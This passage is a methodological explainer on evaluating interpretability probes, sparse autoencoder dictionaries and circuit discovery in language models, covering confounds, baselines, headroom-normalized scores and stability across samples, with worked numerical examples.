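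Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. It also occurred on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so datasets with only one kind do not explain all of it.

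*Latent Undertow* (2026) used the same test with 29 datasets. The best average AUC was 0.918 when a dataset was held out, compared with 0.998 otherwise. Accuracy depended more on which dataset was held out than on the type of probe. An average over held-out datasets can therefore hide complete failures on some of them, so researchers should report the result for each dataset.

Testing a probe on a held-out dataset will not reveal a confound that occurs in every dataset. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that question-answering datasets share many shortcuts, so a model can do well on an unfamiliar dataset by relying on them. Similarly, if every malicious prompt in every dataset is a command and every harmless one is a question, a probe that only detects commands will still do well on the held-out dataset. To detect this, the researcher needs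 a test set with malicious questions and harmless commands.

Probes trained on controlled prompts sometimes generalize well. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on controlled descriptions of spatial layouts also worked on more natural sentences in four languages. A language model wrote the new sentences, and they covered the same subject, so the result is stronger evidence of generalization across wording than across topics.

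### Intensity

A balanced prompt set can still miss the range in which a computation operates if every prompt either lacks a property completely or has it to an extreme degree. Gratings that were too faint or too strong caused a similar problem in the vision example.

Suppose people rate the stakes of a conversation from 0 to 10. In one model, the activation along some direction is z/10, where z is the rating. In another, it is 0 for ratings below 5 and 1 for ratings of 5 or higher. Prompts rated 0 and 10 produce activations of 0 and 1 in both models. A prompt rated 4 distinguishes them, because it produces 0.4 in the first and 0 in the second.

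McKenzie and colleagues used a rating scale from 1 to 10 and removed prompts rated 4 to 7 from both the training and test data. This made the labels clearer, and widely separated groups are efficient for finding a direction. But the reported accuracy does not apply to the middle of the range, where prompts would be hardest for a monitor to classify, and the data cannot show whether the activations change gradually or abruptly there.

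GPT-4o also rated its confidence in each label, which could be used to decide which of these prompts to keep. A rating of 5 may indicate moderate stakes if confidence is high, but it indicates an unclear case if confidence is low. A researcher could find the direction with extreme prompts, then use the confidently rated moderate ones to measure how the activation changes along it.

The standard deception probe may have failed on lies told under pressure partly because of the deception's intensity, but the tests differed in the kind of deception as well as its clarity. A direct test would keep the situation the same and gradually increase the pressure to lie.

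### Feature dictionaries depend on their training text

Researchers can also learn a dictionary of features from the activations without first choosing a property to study. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each pattern of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They train it on the activations a model produces while processing some body of text, so this text is also a stimulus set.

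Training a sparse autoencoder minimizes its average approximation error plus a penalty for using many directions at once. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) points out that an autoencoder may divide a feature into many small pieces and fail to learn rarer features.

Suppose the dictionary has room for one more direction. Using it to divide a common feature more finely would reduce the squared error by 0.01 on 1 in 100 tokens, an average of 0.0001 per token. Using it for a rare feature would reduce the error by 1, but only on 1 in 100,000 tokens, an average of 0.00001, so training favours dividing the common feature. If the training text contained the rare feature in 1 of every 1,000 tokens, the average reduction from adding it would be 0.001, and training would favour adding it. A dictionary trained on general text may therefore lack a feature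 that matters in a specialized experiment, even if the model represents it.

Two dictionaries can differ for reasons other than their training texts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting point. In one case, with 131,000 features, only 30 percent were shared. To measure the effect of the text, a researcher should therefore train several dictionaries on each text. The text has an effect if, for example, dictionaries from the same text share 30 percent of their features while those from different texts share 10 percent, but there is no sign of one if both figures are 30 percent.

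The amount of text also matters. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a sparse autoencoder's approximation of the activations stops improving after relatively little data, but learning the same features reliably takes much more. A small approximation error is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same features. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) aims to remove the dependence on external datasets, but notes that different starting points and settings often produce different features.

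Even with a fixed dictionary, the prompts affect which features seem important. Fomin trained classifiers on dictionary features and measured how much each feature's weight changed when one dataset was missing:

retention = smallest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2 in the full classifier and 0.2 in one trained without a set of emails, its retention is at most 0.1, and it probably helped the classifier recognize those emails. Between 28 and 44 percent of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind. A researcher who explains a classifier by listing its most important features may be describing the datasets.

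### What a prompt set can establish

If a probe trained on crossed prompts succeeds on new kinds of prompt, the activations contain information about the property, and the same simple predictor can read it across the variations tested. As with any decoder, this does not show that later layers use the information, or which computation produced it.

Prompts that cross the property with the format can rule out some computations. Suppose the property raises the activation along its direction by 1 in free-form prompts but only by 0.2 in multiple-choice prompts. Then the model does not simply add separate effects of property and format, at least up to that layer. The format might divide the property's effect, as a mask divides a neuron's response, or it might switch the model to a different computation. Testing the property at several intensities in each format could help distinguish these explanations.

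Changing the activations tests whether the model uses the information. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* reports that moving activations along the probe directions changed the probability of the correct answer, most strongly in the middle layers. However, moving activations along a confounded direction also changes the confound. In the two-direction example, a step of length 1 along the confounded direction (1, 3) moves the activations by 0.32 along the property direction and 0.95 along the format direction. If later layers respond only to the format, the output still changes, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses the property.

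Activation patching between two prompts that differ only in the property avoids this particular error, because the format is the same in both.

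## Judging a probe's score

Recording a language model's activations adds almost no measurement noise, but the labels, the choice of prompts and whatever else the model represents still introduce errors into a probe's score. Even an accurate score means little until the researcher knows how well a probe could have scored without the model.

### What takes the place of measurement noise

Suppose 10 percent of the labels are wrong at random and the two groups of prompts are equally large. In training, these mistakes shrink the difference between the groups' average activations by a fifth but don't change its direction, so a probe trained on enough examples can still find it. In testing, they lower the score however many examples there are, because even a perfect probe would match only 90 percent of the labels. Systematic mistakes are worse because more labels of the same kind reinforce them.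 For example, if a labeller marks every message containing the word "emergency" as high-stakes, the probe learns to detect the word.

Variation in topic and wording averages out if it is unrelated to the property, but this can take many examples. Suppose a model has 4,096 activations per token, this variation is independent and equally large in all of them, and the two groups' true averages are 6 standard deviations apart. The table shows what happens when the probe uses the difference between the measured averages as its direction.

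| Examples per group | Cosine with the true direction | Accuracy on new prompts | Cosine between two probes from separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 95% | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 99.7% | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 99.8% | 0.98 |

With 100 examples per group, the probe is already a good detector, but its direction is mostly noise. Interpreting the direction takes far more data, and even that does not remove a confound.

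Other features can also change a probe's score. A model may represent more features than it has dimensions, in which case their directions cannot all be at right angles. If another feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the probe's, each unit of that feature adds 0.3 to the score. When that feature is unrelated to the property being probed, it raises the average score equally for prompts with and without the property. The difference between the averages stays correct, but the probe may misclassify individual prompts. If the feature is more common in new prompts, their scores rise on average and a fixed threshold flags too many of them.

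Rounding differences between runs usually matter only for prompts close to the threshold. But they can bias the result if the researcher processes the two groups separately, for example at different numerical precision, because the probe may then learn to distinguish the runs. Mixing the groups in every batch prevents this.

### Why a raw score says little

A linear probe trained on 200 examples of 4,096 activations each can fit any labelling, provided that no example's list of activations is a weighted sum of the others. Matching the labels then means solving 200 equations with 4,096 unknown weights, which always has a solution. The probe would therefore reach 100 percent accuracy on its training data even with random labels.

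Accuracy on new examples is informative, but small test sets make it imprecise. An accuracy of 80 percent on 100 independent examples has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 72 to 88 percent. Related examples make it wider. If the 100 prompts are ten paraphrases each of ten facts, and the probe's successes on paraphrases of the same fact have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 9 points.

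The score also depends on how much the target varies. If every prompt has the same label, a probe can always be right without using the activations, which then carry no information about the label. If 95 percent of prompts are harmless, always answering "harmless" gives 95 percent accuracy. For numerical targets, R² measures the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. It corrects for the target's scale but still depends on its spread. A probe whose errors have a variance of 1 has an R² of 0.9 if the target's variance is 10, and 0.5 if it is 2.

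Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, criticize probe losses as a measure of information for this reason. They instead compress groups of activations into a limited set of codes and count how often the codes occur together, which gives an estimate of mutual information. A constant has no mutual information with anything, so it cannot get a high score. But this measure can't exceed the logarithm of the number of codes, and the compression discards some information, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare its values only within one experiment. The compressor is also a trained network, so the result still depends partly on what a network outside the model has learned.

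### Baselines

Training a probe on shuffled labels shows what score the whole procedure produces when the labels are unrelated to the activations. That score can be higher than 50 percent. For example, if a researcher tests a probe on each of 32 layers with 100 examples and reports the best layer, the best score with shuffled labels averages about 60 percent, assuming the layers' scores are independent. But shuffling also removes any link between the labels and a confound, so it cannot reveal that a probe relies on one.

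In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test whether a probe has learned a task itself rather than read the answer from the activations. A control task assigns each word an arbitrary label, the same one wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing words. If a probe labels parts of speech with 97 percent accuracy and predicts the arbitrary labels with 92 percent, most of its success on parts of speech could come from memorizing each word's part of speech.

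A probe on the input text measures what a simple predictor can learn without the model. A second baseline is a probe on an untrained copy of the model, whose random weights still pass on much of the input. If a probe does better on the trained model than on the untrained copy, training has made the property easier to read.

A layer can add some information while discarding other information, so comparing the scores of separate probes can hide what it adds. Suppose a probe explains 70 percent of the variance in a property from the word embeddings (the model's initial representation of each word), 70 percent from a later layer, and 90 percent from both together. The later layer adds 20 points, which comparing the two separate scores would miss. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures this gain. They used it to show that deeper layers carried more information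 beyond the embeddings than separate comparisons had suggested.

Label errors limit the score a perfect probe can reach. If two annotators make independent mistakes and each is right 90 percent of the time, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of prompts. A perfect probe would match either annotator 90 percent of the time, so the annotators' agreement rate underestimates the limit. Using the majority label of three such annotators raises the limit to 97 percent. If the annotators share a bias, though, a probe that reproduces it can score higher than a perfect probe.

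### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts a probe's score on a scale between two such reference points. The researcher first specifies some restricted information, such as the wording of a prompt, and the full information that the model receives. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from the restricted information, and the ceiling is the best it could reach from the full information. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalized score is

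share of headroom = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

An R² of 0.6 is 12.5 percent of the way from a floor of 0.55 to a ceiling of 0.95, but 92 percent of the way from a floor of 0 to a ceiling of 0.65.

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ². The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that the network never sees. To weight the studies correctly, it has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates are spread. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight:

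T = log Σᵢ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the estimates. Garg generated the data and so could calculate both exactly. In a second dataset, sampling variance was the main source of uncertainty. The table shows the results for the largest network and two results for scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. For scGPT, the floor comes from how thoroughly the experimenters sequenced each cell.

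| Data | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies, original data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Studies, shifted data | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| scGPT, first dataset | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| scGPT, second dataset | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.52 |

The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on the shifted data, but the probe still recovered about the same share of the headroom between floor and ceiling. The ceiling had also fallen, because the estimates contained less information about τ², so the lower score does not by itself indicate a worse representation. Conditional probing alone would not have shown this, because the gain it measures roughly halved. Headroom can also disappear because the floor rises, which happens when the target hardly depends on the hidden variable.

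A steady share of headroom doesn't mean the whole computation still worked. On the original data, the largest network's prediction error was within 3 percent of the error achievable when τ² is known. On the shifted data, it was about twice that benchmark. Part of the gap was unavoidable because the shifted data contained less information about τ², but the network may also have made worse use of what it represented.

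Garg then calculated floors for published probes on language models and on Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. In Othello, placing a disc can turn over the opponent's discs, so the list of moves shows who placed each disc but not directly who owns it now. Garg calculated the floor for the board from the placements alone, and the floors for the other targets from short sequences of words and letters. Garg set all these ceilings to 1 and used accuracy instead of R².

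| Target | Floor | Linear probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Board as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The two Othello rows describe the same board. If the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, finding the disc's colour also requires knowing whose turn it is, and combining the two is not a linear operation. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong description of the target.

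The truth probe is convincing because it was tested on translations, where what a text classifier learns from the number comparisons is useless, even though wording alone predicts the truth within those comparisons with at least 97 percent accuracy. For the user's gender, the wording predicts almost as well as the activations do. The conversations used for that probe, which reads Llama-2-Chat, were written by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself to reveal each attribute, so the data cannot show whether the model forms its own picture of the user. The headroom for gender is also only 0.08, so a change of one percentage point in the floor or the probe's accuracy changes the share by about a tenth. Garg recommends comparing the raw scores in such cases.

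The scale also works for brains, but the ceiling is not a strict upper limit there because a brain receives inputs that the experimenter does not measure. Garg applied the scale to a region of somatosensory cortex that responds to arm movements, where neural activity recovered 72 percent of the headroom for one component of the force on the hand.

### Predicting activations from features

Scores for two different targets do not show which has more influence on the activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, trained probes on wav2vec2, a speech model, and identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer. They then reversed the direction and predicted the activations from the features, as neuroscientists do with encoding models. This encoding probe works in three steps:

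1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the activations from all the features together.
2. Remove one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much more variance is left unexplained.
3. Repeat this for the other groups, and for pairs of groups that may overlap.

Decoding accuracy and share of variance can rank the same variables differently. Suppose one activation is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the speaker, with noise of standard deviation 0.02, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the sound, with noise of standard deviation 1. A decoder identifies the speaker almost perfectly and the sound 84 percent of the time. But the speaker accounts for 0.5 percent of the total variance across both activations, and the sound for 50 percent.

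In wav2vec2, sounds and acoustic properties contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did. After Shen and colleagues trained the model further to recognize speakers, speaker identity accounted for almost all of the activations in its top layers. A decoder could still identify sounds from those layers better than chance, although sounds contributed very little to the activations there.

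The encoding probe also helps separate correlated features. A decoder that detects nouns may only be detecting particular words. Shen and colleagues gave the encoding probe both the words and their grammatical roles, and its predictions got worse when they removed the grammatical features but kept the words. This supports the idea that grammar contributes separately, but the control for words was incomplete. They represented each word with 100 numbers, from which a linear classifier could recover its part of speech only 63 percent of the time. Some of grammar's apparent contribution could therefore come from information about the words that those numbers leave out.

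Comparisons between groups of features also depend on how many numbers describe each group. Reducing the word description from 100 numbers to 25 cut its measured contribution to about 57 percent of the original. Shen and colleagues emphasize comparing the same group across models, which avoids this problem. A feature that explains little variance may still control the output, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

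### Stability across samples and analysis choices

A result should also hold for a new sample of prompts and under reasonable changes to the analysis. Researchers have studied this most closely for circuit discovery. This method scores each connection in a network by how much patching it changes the output, averages the scores over prompts and keeps the connections with the highest averages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat the resulting circuit as an estimate with sampling error.

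In GPT-2 small, a connection's exact score often varied between prompts by about half its average. The fast approximations that researchers use on larger models were noisier still. Choosing a fixed number of connections magnifies small errors. Suppose the last connection to enter a circuit has a true average score of 0.50 and the first one left out has 0.49, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts. If their scores are independent, a sample of 100 prompts ranks them in the wrong order 39 percent of the time. Separating their averages by two standard errors would take 5,000 prompts, although the difference hardly matters.

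Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled the same prompts with replacement, and about 0.8 when they used newly generated or paraphrased prompts. Analysis choices could affect the overlap far more. In one small Llama model, two versions of the analysis produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model equally often, on about a fifth of the prompts.

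Such a result may mean that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, or that the estimates are noisy. The first is a problem of structural identifiability and the second of practical identifiability, and more prompts help only with the second. Méloux and colleagues point out that instability alone cannot distinguish the two, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Reporting each connection's score with its uncertainty would also be useful, because it shows whether the changes affect the main connections or only those near the cutoff.

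Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced some of the noise in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Their scoring method tracks how each activation changes as the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, instead of assuming a constant rate of change. Across four models and three tasks, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as they did with the earlier method, and often more.

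Better scoring did not remove the differences between prompt templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates that tested whether a verb agrees with its noun fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. This need not conflict with the overlap of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts, because they did not paraphrase the verb task, and averaging over a fixed mixture of templates can give a stable circuit even if each template uses a different one.

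Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They also infer that models use redundant algorithms, but the evidence for this is weaker because one algorithm can run on different connections. A researcher could test this inference by checking whether the same intermediate variables appear in both groups of templates and have the same effects.

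Their paper also explains why some individual prompts have very large errors. Researchers often calculate the error by dividing the difference between the circuit's effect and the full model's effect by the full model's effect. If the model's effect is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.7, the error is 0.4. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the error is 20, although the difference is still 0.2. When the model's effect is small, as when the headroom is small, the raw difference is easier to interpret.

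### Reading one published score

In a 2024 paper, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places around the world from a language model's activations at the end of each place's name. With Llama-2-70B, the R² on places left out of the probe's training was 0.91.

Garg found that a predictor given only the spelling of the names scores 0.61, with a 95 percent interval from 0.59 to 0.62. The probe scores 0.91, so it achieves (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 77 percent, of the possible improvement over spelling alone. A better spelling-based predictor would lower this share, and a maximum achievable score below 1 would raise it. But the gap between 0.61 and 0.91 is large enough to support the claim that the activations contain information about location that the probe did not learn from the spelling of its training examples.

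A probe can get a high R² from coarse information about location. An R² of 0.91 leaves a typical error of 0.3 (√0.09) times the standard deviation of the target. If the longitudes of the places had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error would be 21 degrees, more than 2,000 kilometres at the equator. For places within New York City, the same kind of probe reached only 0.36, which is within the interval of 0.29 to 0.37 around the floor of 0.33. The model may still represent where places in the city are, but this score is not evidence that it does.

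The score also doesn't show that the model represents coordinates. If 90 percent of the variance in location lies between countries, a probe could reach an R² of 0.90 on a model that stored only each place's country. Gurnee and Tegmark considered a similar possibility and tested their probes on whole regions left out of the probes' training. Adding country to the floor would address the problem directly, because a probe could then exceed the floor only by predicting differences within countries.

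A claim about computation must also cover how the model uses the information. For example, a model might decide which of two cities is farther north by comparing their latitudes or by recalling which cities people describe as northern. To test this, a researcher could choose pairs of cities in the same country and move one city's activations along the latitude direction in small steps. If the model compares latitudes, its answer should reverse near the point where the two decoded latitudes are equal, and replacing the other city should shift that point. Steps of the same length in the longitude direction should not reverse the answer. The model's answers about the city's climate should also stay the same. If they change, the steps may have altered a general impression of being northern instead of the latitude.
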